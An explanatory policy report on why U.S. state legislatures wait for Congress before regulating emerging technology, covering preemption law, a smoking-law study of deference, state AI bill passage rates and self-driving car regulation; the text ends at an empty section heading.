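# Why State Legislatures Wait for Federal Action on Emerging Technology

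## What waiting for Congress means in a state legislature

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate a new technology. Congress passes statutes for the whole country, and federal agencies write detailed regulations under them. Each of the fifty state legislatures has a general power to protect health, safety and welfare within its state's borders. It can use that power without federal permission, so it can write rules for self-driving cars or artificial intelligence (AI) before Congress does. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow.

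Many state lawmakers hold off on regulating emerging technology, arguing that Congress or a federal agency should go first. Deferral is a state's decision not to regulate, or to delay regulating, because it expects or prefers federal action.

State legislatures have some good reasons to wait for Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that national rules work best in markets with large economies of scale, such as commercial aviation, where the cost of complying with many different regimes outweighs the benefit of local choice. People who want a single national rule usually call the alternative a patchwork. A state that goes first may also waste its effort. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took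 effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it.

The history of car exhaust rules suggests that state laws help push Congress to act, and that a state that waits reduces that pressure. California set the first American limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider limits too. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965, and in 1967 it overrode state rules but let California alone seek a waiver.

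### How a bill passes or dies

The steps in the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* are typical. A legislator introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee that handles its subject. The committee can pass the bill, rewrite it, reject it or take no action. A rules committee then picks the bills that the full chamber will vote on, and it can also take no action. If the bill passes after a floor debate, it goes through the same steps in the other chamber (every state but Nebraska has two), and both must agree on one text. The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. In Washington, two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. A bill that hasn't completed these steps when the session ends, or in some states the two-year term, is dead.

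Time is short in almost every state legislature. According to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, 46 legislatures hold a regular session every year, but Utah limits its session to 45 calendar days and Florida to 60. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. Berry (2023) reported in *Only a fraction of bills actually become law* that Texas lawmakers filed some 10,000 bills and resolutions in 2023. That is about 70 a day over a regular session of at most 140 days. A Texas bill that fails in May cannot be taken up again until January of the year after next, unless the governor calls a special session.

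Legislatures are also short of money and staff. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) groups them by workload, pay and staff. Its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) reports that legislatures in the full-time, best-resourced group average 1,250 staff and pay members about $82,000 a year. Those in the part-time group average 160 staff and pay about $18,000, so most of their members need another job. These figures date from 2014 and 2015.

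Political scientists combine such measures in an index of legislative professionalism. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire, 2023) compares each legislature's pay, days in session and staff with those of Congress and weights the three equally, so a score of 1.00 means parity with Congress. For 2021, California scored 0.732, the median state 0.235 and New Hampshire 0.062. The count of session days is the least reliable part, particularly for 2020, when the pandemic kept some sessions open unusually long. In the studies Squire reviews, less professional legislatures were more likely to copy bills from elsewhere, while more professional ones introduced more bills on scientific questions and were more likely to adopt complex regulation.

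Part-time legislators have only a few weeks to deal with the budget, the schools and any unfamiliar technology, so "Congress is working on it" is an easy reason to set the technology aside. Capacity cannot explain every case, though. California has the highest score in the country, but its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024.

### Five forms of deferral

Deferral can happen at any point along the route from introduction to enforcement, and it takes five main forms.

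The easiest way for a legislature to wait for Congress is to let a bill die. The committee chair can leave it unscheduled, or the leadership can keep it off the floor, without having to explain why. Existing law then stays as it was.

A legislature can instead replace the bill with a study by a task force or commission that reports back later. Fu and Phillips-Robins, using a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, report that sixteen states passed laws in 2024 creating bodies to evaluate AI in state government and society. A study may be a real attempt to learn something, a way to drop the bill without voting it down, or both.

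A veto is public and comes after both chambers have passed the bill. Newsom's veto of the 2024 bill, SB 1047, is the best-known example in AI, and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a different kind of AI bill in 2025. Governors normally give written reasons for a veto, which makes this form the easiest to study.

Postponing a law's start date leaves the law in place but delays its effect. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and at a special session in August 2025 its lawmakers moved the start date to June 30, 2026. A delay can have more than one reason. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law's scope, and lawmakers had just failed to agree on how to revise it.

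Finally, a state can enact its rule with a clause that yields to federal law. The mildest version is a federal-equivalence clause, under which the state accepts compliance with a comparable federal rule in place of its own. For example, if a state requires companies to report serious accidents, a company can meet that requirement by filing the same report with a federal agency. Stronger versions end the state rule once a federal one takes effect. Unlike the other four forms of waiting, this one protects people in the meantime. Connecticut and Maine used a related device in 2013 and 2014, though they waited for other states rather than Congress, when they passed labeling laws for genetically modified food that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones.

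### What federal law displaces

Behind all five forms is the prospect of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, divide the subject as the courts do:

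- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971, for example, bars states from enforcing boat safety standards that are not identical to the federal ones.
- Field preemption: federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is an example, and there even a state rule that agrees with the federal one falls.
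- Conflict preemption: a person cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court's illustration is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent.

Courts look for what Congress intended and have often presumed that it did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety unless it made that clear. Adkins and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. The field that federal law occupies can also be narrow. California barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their spent fuel, and the Court let the law stand because the state's reasons were economic.

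The most important question for a state deciding whether to wait is whether the eventual federal rule will be a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states set stricter rules. The Clean Water Act, for example, overrides weaker state pollution standards but allows tougher ones, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization. A ceiling prevents states from adding stricter rules. The federal meat inspection law forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules on that ground even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets. A strict state law passed early would survive a floor but not a ceiling, and lawmakers rarely know in advance which one they will get.

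State legislators who wait for Congress can be fairly confident that if it preempts state law, it will also set some federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress does not typically displace state law without a replacement. The AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have broken that pattern by temporarily banning enforcement of most state AI laws without replacing them.

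### What federal silence does

State legislatures often wait when Congress has passed no law. A pending federal bill does not preempt state law, so a state that declines to act because of one is making a political choice that no court would have forced on it.

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts read that grant as a limit on the states even where Congress has not acted. If a state law treats local and outside businesses alike, courts generally uphold it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

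A federal agency's decision not to regulate is harder to classify. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). In 1967 the Federal Power Commission ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the wholesale rates of rural power cooperatives supervised by another federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration. For the next twelve years, the Arkansas cooperative's wholesale rates were not closely regulated, unlike those of nearly every other electric utility. In 1979 the state commission asserted jurisdiction over the cooperative's rates, and the cooperative sued.

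The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the cooperative's general principle that when federal authorities forgo regulation because they have concluded that an area is best left unregulated, the decision has "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". But the Federal Power Commission had not regulated because it concluded that its statute gave it no power to do so, and it had urged Congress to grant it some. The Court let Arkansas regulate by a vote of seven to two.

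*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002, text at FindLaw) tested the principle on an agency that did have the power. Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after falling from a ski boat and being hit by its propeller. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer in an Illinois court, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards for eighteen months and decided in 1990 not to require them. An advisory panel had found that guards might cause blunt injuries and would slow boats down, and that refitting every existing boat would cost too much. The manufacturer argued that the Coast Guard's deliberate decision not to require guards barred the lawsuit.

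All nine justices disagreed. The Coast Guard had judged only that the accident data did not meet the demanding test for a federal rule. It had not decided that states should leave propellers alone, nor had it rejected guards as unsafe. The justices also noted that when the boat safety law was new, the Secretary of Transportation kept existing state rules in force as a stopgap until federal ones could replace them.

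An agency's decision did displace state law in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among passive restraints, devices such as airbags that work without any action by the driver, because it wanted a mix on the road while costs fell and the public got used to them. The Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because the claim would have defeated that plan. *Geier* is not a case of pure inaction, since the agency had issued a regulation that offered options. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over rear seatbelts even though federal rules also offered a choice there, because that choice was not a significant aim of the regulation.

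Whether a federal decision not to regulate blocks state law depends on the agency's reasons. States remain free to act if the agency declined because it lacked the power or had too little evidence, but they might not be if it decided to leave the choice to manufacturers. A state lawmaker who argues only that an agency considered a technology and declined to regulate it has not yet given a legal reason for the state not to act.

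### Why a dead bill proves little

The law of preemption tells a state when it must stand aside. Finding out whether a state stood aside by choice is a matter of evidence, and the evidence is often poor. Most bills die, and they die quietly. CalMatters (2024), a news organization that covers California's government, traced what happened to the 2,403 bills that failed in the state's 2023–24 session:

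| How the bill died | Bills |
|---|---|
| Suspense file of an appropriations committee | 1,045 |
| No hearing | 668 |
| Withdrawal by the author | 364 |
| No further action after at least one hearing | 274 |
| Too few members voting | 27 |
| A majority voting no | 25 |

The appropriations committees use the suspense file to hold bills above a modest cost threshold, and sometimes bills that are merely awkward. They don't announce a vote count for the bills that stay there. Authors sometimes withdraw a bill because they have learned privately that it will not pass. In Indiana, 67 percent of the state Senate's bills died in committee in 2023, and more than 40 percent never got a hearing, according to Indiana Public Broadcasting. Colorado voters tried to fix the problem in 1988 by requiring a public hearing for every bill, but Peverill Squire, who compiles the professionalism index, told CalMatters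 it was not clear that this had increased transparency.

The word "defer" can be misleading, because a South Dakota committee can kill a bill by "deferring" it to the 41st day of a 40-day session.

A drone or privacy bill that vanishes while Congress is debating the same subject may therefore have died of cost, or of a crowded calendar, or because one chairman disliked it. One way around the problem is statistical, and researchers have applied it to smoking laws, asking whether states passed fewer of them when federal action looked likely. For a single bill, the case for deferral depends on the answers to four questions:

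1. Who asked for the wait?
2. What reason is on record?
3. What did the federal government do next?
4. What happened in the meantime?

It matters who asks a legislature to wait for Congress, because the same industry can want opposite things at different times. Food manufacturers lobbied Congress for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s only after many states had begun to consider labeling bills. A company that asks a state to leave a subject to Congress may be backing a federal bill, or it may be fighting every bill at both levels.

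A veto message or a sponsor's statement is good evidence of the reason given for waiting, but a committee's silence is almost none. Stated reasons can be pretexts, so what the federal government does afterward matters. Congress may set a floor or a ceiling for state law, an agency may act instead, or years may pass with neither.

General law still applies during a regulatory vacuum, the period in which no state or federal rule addresses a risk. Sprietsma's husband could sue for negligence even though no propeller rule was in force anywhere, but only after the accident. It then took seven years and a Supreme Court ruling to establish that federal law did not bar his claim.

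## Smoking restrictions, 1975 to 2000: a measurement of deference

Between 1975 and 2000, Congress held many hearings on the health effects of tobacco but passed few laws about it. Most states restricted smoking in public places during those years, some much sooner than others. *Top-Down Federalism* (McCann, Shipan and Volden, 2015) used this history to measure deferral nationwide. If legislators tend to wait for Congress, states should pass fewer smoking laws just after a burst of activity in Washington.

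### Two rival hypotheses

The three political scientists began with two opposing predictions. Under the *increased attention hypothesis*, a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy when Congress takes up the issue. State legislators have more problems than time, and they can take a congressional hearing as a sign that an issue matters and that a law on it would have some support. Hearings also save them research, since witnesses have already debated the options and their side effects. Advocates who follow the debate in Washington can bring the same arguments to the state capitol.

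Under the *intergovernmental deference hypothesis*, a state becomes less likely to act. Legislators may decide that a state law is unnecessary if a federal one is coming, and may be glad to drop a divisive subject, especially if they like the direction Congress is taking. They may also learn from the hearings that the policy is unpopular or hard to get right. Those lessons alone could reduce adoptions, so a fall in adoptions does not by itself prove that states were waiting for Congress.

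McCann and colleagues expected both hypotheses to hold, in different states. A professional legislature has the staff and session days to take up a new issue, and its members, many of whom want higher office, watch Washington closely. The researchers expected members of part-time legislatures to defer instead. They also predicted that federal debate would help most where health lobbies were strong enough to exploit it. They conceded that the opposite was possible, since a weak legislature might depend on Congress for ready-made ideas, and advocates might shift their efforts from the states to Congress once it took an interest.

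### Counting hearings and laws

Smoking suited the test because Congress discussed it constantly and left most of the lawmaking to the states. The researchers controlled for the main exception, the Synar amendment of 1992, which tied some federal grants to state limits on cigarette sales to minors.

They found 1,292 hearing days and bills in Congress that mentioned tobacco, then kept those about health: 98 hearing days and 403 bills. For each year, they put the numbers of House bills, Senate bills and hearing days on a common scale and added them up. The score averages zero and ranges from −2.15 in 1980 to 4.03 in 1997. One unit equals roughly one extra four-day hearing, or four extra Senate bills.

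They recorded the year in which each state first restricted smoking in government buildings, which 40 states did, and in restaurants, which 32 did. A state stayed in the data until it adopted the law, which left 678 yearly observations for government buildings and 807 for restaurants. They then estimated how the federal score in one year changed the odds of adoption in the next, a lag that allows for the time it takes to pass a bill. The odds are the chance that a state adopts the law divided by the chance that it doesn't.

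The model also includes the federal score for the current year, to account for news that influenced both Congress and the states. Other controls cover tobacco growing, smoking rates, party control, the ideology of the state government, local ordinances and neighboring states' laws.

### What happened after Congress talked

On average, the federal score had no significant effect on either kind of law in the following year. States did adopt more laws in the same years that Congress was busier, which suggests that both were reacting to the same events.

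The average hid a split. When the researchers let the effect of federal activity vary with legislative professionalism, the restaurant estimates came out as follows:

change in log odds per unit of federal activity = −0.311 + 1.276 × professionalism

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a change of −0.311 multiplies the odds by about 0.73, a cut of 27 percent. For government buildings the two numbers are −0.098 and 0.995. Working both equations at three levels of professionalism gives:

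| Professionalism | Restaurants, log odds | Restaurants, odds | Government buildings, odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.311 | −27% | −9% |
| 0.204 (the mean) | −0.051 | −5% | +11% |
| 0.5 | +0.327 | +39% | +49% |

The restaurant effect changes sign where professionalism equals 0.311 ÷ 1.276, or about 0.244, just above the median state's score in 2021. Near that point the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. McCann and colleagues claim deference only for the least professional legislatures, such as those of New Hampshire, North Dakota, South Dakota and New Mexico, and estimate the cut there at about 30 percent. No legislature scored zero, however, and the lowest score in their data, 0.027 for New Hampshire in 2003, gives a cut of 24 percent.

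A state without a restaurant law had only about a 3.8 percent chance of adopting one in a given year, and a 27 percent cut in the odds lowers that to about 2.8 percent. But congressional activity was sometimes much more than one unit above average. At its 1997 peak, if the relationship held that far out, the odds in a state near zero would have been about 70 percent lower than in an ordinary year.

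The results for government buildings show only half of the pattern. Federal activity reliably raised adoptions where legislative professionalism was above about 0.26, but the negative estimate at the bottom of the scale could easily be due to chance. McCann and colleagues suggest that restaurant rules were more contentious, and that less professional legislatures were more willing to leave a hard fight to Congress. This is a guess, though a sensible one, since a legislature that restricts smoking in its own offices has few opponents, while restaurant owners were many and vocal.

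To test the effect of lobbying, the researchers replaced professionalism with the share of a state's lobbyists who worked for health organizations, which averaged 8.4 percent. Federal activity reliably increased restaurant laws only where that share exceeded 18 percent, and government building laws only where it exceeded 10 percent. In a state where a fifth of lobbyists worked on health, the odds rose by an estimated 30 percent or so for restaurants and 40 percent for government buildings with each unit of federal activity. With hardly any health lobbyists, the restaurant estimate was negative, but with weak statistical support. The lobbyist data are cruder than the rest because a single count from the early 1990s is used for all 26 years.

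### How much weight the result can bear

The finding held when the researchers removed the five most professional states, when they used legislators' pay in place of the full index, and when they weighted hearings more heavily than bills.

The evidence for this effect is still limited, because the restaurant model has eighteen explanatory variables and only about thirty adoptions. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Adding the link between professionalism and federal activity barely improved the model's fit as measured by the AIC, which fell from 247.2 to 245.1 (lower is better for both measures used here). The fit got slightly worse on the BIC, which penalizes extra variables more heavily and rose from 331.7 to 334.3.

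McCann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only one policy area and two features of states, and they could not fully rule out that states and Congress were responding to the same events, with some states responding late. That objection weakens the positive result more than the negative one, because a late response to the same events should produce more laws, and the least professional states passed fewer.

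The study also covered only laws that passed. The data omit bills that Congress's activity helped to kill in committee, so the researchers expect their estimates are too low. They did not trace influence from states to Congress, although a few pioneering states may have prompted the federal hearings.

The biggest gap in the data is evidence of legislators' motives, since there are no veto messages, speeches or interviews. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, the researchers' short summary for the public, says that weaker legislatures held back "perhaps in the hopes that Congress would take this issue off their plates". If so, the hope was misplaced, because Congress tried and failed to pass new smoking restrictions in those years.

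### Whether the pattern carries over to AI bills

McCann and colleagues expected similar results in areas such as gun control and education, where Congress is active but passes little, states pass a lot, and people disagree about the best policy and its effects. State AI legislation fits that description well. But they also chose smoking because it was simple enough for any legislature to write a law on, and AI is not. A small legislature might pass nothing on AI even if Congress had never mentioned it, and that would look just like deference on a map of state laws.

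Most state AI bills fail. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) has figures for 2018 to 2022, and *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, has later totals. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, includes only bills that could affect industry, and nine of the twenty it lists as successes were still waiting for a governor's decision.

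| Period and scope | Bills | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022, all AI bills | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| 2024, all AI bills | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025, all AI bills | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2025, bills affecting industry | 210 | 20 | 10% |

Even these figures overstate the amount of regulation. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, found that only 26 of the 2025 AI laws directly regulated AI companies. But low passage rates alone are weak evidence of deferral.

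Passage rates for state AI bills vary widely by type. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) followed 386 bills up to October 20, 2025. Legislatures had passed 38.6 percent of the bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government itself handles AI, but only 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals had the lowest passage rate. The contrast resembles the one between smoking restrictions in government buildings and in restaurants. Denford and colleagues "suspect" that governance bills pass because they meet little ideological resistance, and that protective bills stall because legislators have to decide what counts as fair, but they did not test either explanation.

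The researchers mainly look for combinations of state characteristics that go with bills passing or failing. States with a weak business environment, or with few highly educated or technical workers, tended not to pass AI bills. The researchers attribute this to a lack of outside expertise and pressure, which is plausible but is their interpretation of economic indicators. Bills also did not pass in a group of rich, Democratic-leaning states, where the researchers "speculate" that the local technology industry may persuade legislators to slow down.

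This analysis cannot confirm or refute that state legislatures deferred to Congress. It uses six characteristics of each state (income, success in reducing poverty, human capital, business environment, the governor's party and voters' political leaning), and none measures the legislature's capacity or what Congress was doing. It also treats a bill as active until someone formally ends it, so a bill that a committee had left for Congress to deal with would still count as active.

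Parinandi and colleagues came closer to the smoking study's method, following each state year by year until it adopted an AI law. They found that legislative professionalism had no significant effect. This is consistent with the smoking study, in which professionalism had a significant effect only in combination with federal activity. Parinandi and colleagues left federal activity out, so they could not have found that combined effect. In their data, high unemployment and inflation went with fewer AI laws, and full Democratic control of a state went with somewhat more.

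They also examined about 3,000 individual votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. The estimated chance of a yes vote on consumer protection bills was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans. They found no clear party divide on bills to promote the industry. These votes are some evidence of who opposes AI rules, but a legislator who prefers to wait for Congress can usually avoid voting because the bill never reaches the floor.

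Since then, the sponsor's party has not predicted a bill's success in any simple way. Gluck and colleagues found that Republicans were the main sponsors of about 25 percent of the bills introduced in 2025 but about 40 percent of those enacted.

The raw numbers by state are also mixed on whether more professional legislatures pass more bills. Half of the twenty industry bills that Gluck and colleagues list as passed came from California and New York, which have two of the most professional legislatures. But Utah and Texas, whose legislatures spend far less time in session, passed two each. Professional legislatures consider more bills and may pass a smaller share of them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports that on the five most common AI topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Denford and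 colleagues found the same tendency in richer and better-educated states.

Forming a study committee is a common way to defer action, but it may still lead to legislation. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have set up committees on AI, and earlier research found that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped, or states already keen on regulation may have been more likely to create them.

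*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Among those who replied, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only 129 offices replied, about 2 percent, and none were in California or Texas. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the 65 percent may well be too high.

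The question also did not mention Congress. It offered a choice between starting now and holding off because too little was known about AI, so a legislator could sincerely want AI rules soon and still think that Congress should write them. The closest the survey came to measuring deference was a ranking of seven voices that policymakers should listen to on AI, in which Democrats placed the federal government somewhat higher than Republicans did.

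Jacobson and colleagues also studied AI laws that states had enacted, and one case resembles the smoking study's lobbying result. Idaho acted on its own in 2019, passing a law on software that assesses defendants before trial. A trade group for bail insurers pushed for the bill and helped draft it because such software threatened its members' business.

The newest figures look a little like the smoking pattern, with some states apparently holding back while others continued. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, 2026, against 121 by the same date in 2025, but the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may be part of the reason, although ten of the states without a new law were still in session. That pressure included threats to sue states and withhold money, which are much stronger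 than a hearing. Brennen compared states with and without new laws by party control and by the federal broadband money at stake, and neither explained which states had held back. The smoking study suggests comparing them by legislative professionalism as well.

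## Self-driving cars

Federal officials have had the power to set safety standards for cars since 1966, so state legislators had good reason to expect federal standards for self-driving cars, but none have been issued. By 2018 nearly half the states had passed their own laws. Meanwhile, federal officials first asked states to allow self-driving cars on the road only for testing, and later asked them to remove obstacles to their use.

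### Who regulates a car without a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the U.S. Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles. It sets safety standards for new cars and can order recalls of defective ones. States regulate drivers through licenses, traffic laws and insurance rules.

Self-driving software blurs this line. Sarah Light, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, pointed out in The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill Leaves Safety Gaps* that a manufacturer can now program in advance what used to be the driver's job. A state can use a driving test to check whether a person can get past a construction site safely, but whether a robotaxi can do so is also a question about equipment.

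How much the line blurs depends on how automated the car is. The Department of Transportation uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives some of the time, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human help but works only in certain places and conditions, like a robotaxi limited to a few cities. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

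By default, states could regulate automated driving, because under the 1966 law only a NHTSA standard displaces state rules on the same subject, and NHTSA had adopted none in this area. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, updated in May 2018, attributes this to the years it takes to write a standard and the risk that one for such a fast-moving technology would be obsolete when it took effect. NHTSA's quicker tools were also limited. A letter interpreting an existing rule could take months or years, and an exemption covered at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year.

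### State laws and federal advice, 2012 to 2018

Florida passed its first self-driving car law in 2012. By the following spring several states had expressly allowed the cars under certain conditions, and many more were considering it. Some of those states, and the companies that wanted to test there, asked NHTSA for advice.

States got federal guidance on May 30, 2013, in NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The agency "strongly recommended" that states keep self-driving cars off public roads except for testing, as Laurenza reported at the time in *NHTSA's Drive For Automated Vehicle Safety*. It thought it was too soon to tell whether anyone could build a car that drove itself safely everywhere, and it knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a person in the driver's seat ready to take control. This federal request for deferral was unusual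 because it asked states to put off permitting a technology, while requests in most other fields ask them to put off restricting one.

NHTSA's advice then changed twice. In an update early in 2016, NHTSA (2016) promised best-practice guidance for industry within six months. The guidance, released that September, listed fifteen points for companies to address, and NHTSA asked each company testing the cars for a letter explaining how it met them. An accompanying model policy suggested that each state name a lead agency and set up an application process for testing, and the U.S. Department of Transportation described the goal as a "consistent national framework". According to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet*, states would keep their traditional control of licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability.

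A year later the Trump administration cut the fifteen points to twelve, dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. It made the letters voluntary and removed a statement that the guidelines might one day become binding. The department now wrote that state laws did not all have to match, so long as they promoted innovation and the quick, widespread adoption of the cars. It also strongly encouraged states not to turn the voluntary guidance into law. A legislature that had been waiting for federal guidance since 2013 would have received three different versions in just over four years.

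Many legislatures did not wait for federal action. By May 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, 22 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on self-driving vehicles, and governors in ten states had issued executive orders. Legislators in 33 states introduced bills in 2017, so at least ten states considered a bill that year and had no law the following spring. For the reasons already given, the failure of those bills is weak evidence of legislators' motives.

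The laws that passed varied widely. Florida let anyone with a valid driver's license operate a self-driving car and did not require the operator to be in it. Michigan allowed the cars on public roads and set up a testing center. Tennessee stopped its cities from banning them. North Dakota and Utah ordered studies of safety standards, which is the closest any of these laws came to deferral. North Dakota also had one of the least professional legislatures in the smoking research, but two states are too few to show a pattern.

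### What Congress would have taken from the states

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017, after a unanimous committee vote. The Senate's commerce committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, that autumn, also by voice vote. Both bills would have changed the 1966 arrangement by stopping states from regulating how the cars perform even before a federal standard existed.

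| | SELF DRIVE Act (House) | AV START Act (Senate committee) |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on design, construction or performance | None, unless identical to federal law | None on many aspects of the cars, until NHTSA sets standards |
| What states keep | Registration, licensing, insurance, policing and crash investigation, unless they unreasonably restrict the cars | Fewer powers listed, and no licensing rule that discriminates against disabled people |
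| What companies must file | Safety letters at first, then assessments under a rule due within two years | A safety report on nine subjects within 90 days |
| May the department hold cars back until it has reviewed the filing? | No | No |
| Exempt vehicles per maker per year | Rising from 2,500 to 100,000 | A similar rise on a slightly different timetable |

The Senate's expiry clause would have done little for the states. It would still have kept them from regulating during the years when no federal rule existed, and once NHTSA had set a standard, the 1966 law would have displaced conflicting state rules anyway.

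The states' associations objected to the House bill. NCSL, the legislatures' association, complained in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017) that it extended federal control from the vehicle to its operation, and so would stop states from regulating the operator of a highly automated car. NCSL had sent the House two letters jointly with the governors' association and the associations of state highway officials, motor vehicle administrators and highway safety offices. The Senate bill appeared three weeks later with the same language, and NCSL urged readers of *Senate Releases Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation That Pre-empts States* (2017) to ask their members of Congress to oppose it. State and local governments also wanted seats on the federal advisory committees, notice of proposed exemptions, and a clear statement that they could go on enforcing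 traffic laws.

Light also found a gap in the drafting. Until NHTSA wrote its rule, the House bill required companies to file whatever safety letter the agency's current guidance called for, but the 2017 guidance, issued less than a week after the House vote, called for none. There might therefore have been no state or federal rule for at least two years, and the bill never required NHTSA to adopt binding performance standards. The bill did leave injured people free to sue. Light preferred to let states keep experimenting until NHTSA acted. Light's second choice was to copy the California waiver in the exhaust rules, which also lets other states adopt California's standard.

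On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to detect a woman crossing the street and killed her, although a backup driver was at the wheel. Five days later, a Tesla with its automated controls on hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. That month, five senators, three of them from the commerce committee, wrote to the committee's chairman asking for changes to the Senate bill, including its limits on state law. The Congressional Research Service blamed the crashes for the bill's delay. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and preemption was one of several disputes that had delayed it.

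### Arizona, California and the crashes

With no federal standard or statute, a few states set the rules in practice. Arizona's came from its governor, Doug Ducey. His 2015 executive order told state agencies to support testing, and another in March 2018 set terms for cars with nobody inside. An executive order doesn't need the legislature's approval, so a governor can issue or reverse one quickly. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state after the Tempe death, which came less than three weeks after the second order.

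A state that followed NHTSA's 2013 advice could have had the same crash as the one in Tempe, so the crash does not prove that Arizona should have waited. The advice accepted testing but no other use, and the Uber car was on a test with a backup driver. Tighter conditions on testing might have prevented the crash, and Arizona was free to set them.

California chose to regulate self-driving cars through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and deploying the cars, and it can change or suspend them. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after an accident in San Francisco. Another car had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise then halted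 its driverless cars everywhere.

NHTSA mainly contributed information in these years. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The reports help regulators find defects, which can lead to recalls, but the order sets no standard for how a car must drive.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which shares a parent company, Alphabet, with Google, had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway rides earlier that year because its cars had been driving into construction zones at speed. After the company returned to the freeways, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent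 hazard" warning*. In a second incident, caught on video by a driver, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company's statement, reprinted in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026), says that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that service continues on surface streets, with over half a million trips a week. One state agency therefore changed how the country's leading robotaxi company operates as far away as Miami.

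In 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress to give NHTSA a similar power, "imminent hazard authority", which would have let the agency act at once against a serious safety risk. Congress did not grant it, and the Transportation Department's 2016 policy raised the idea again.

### Federal rules and bills in 2026

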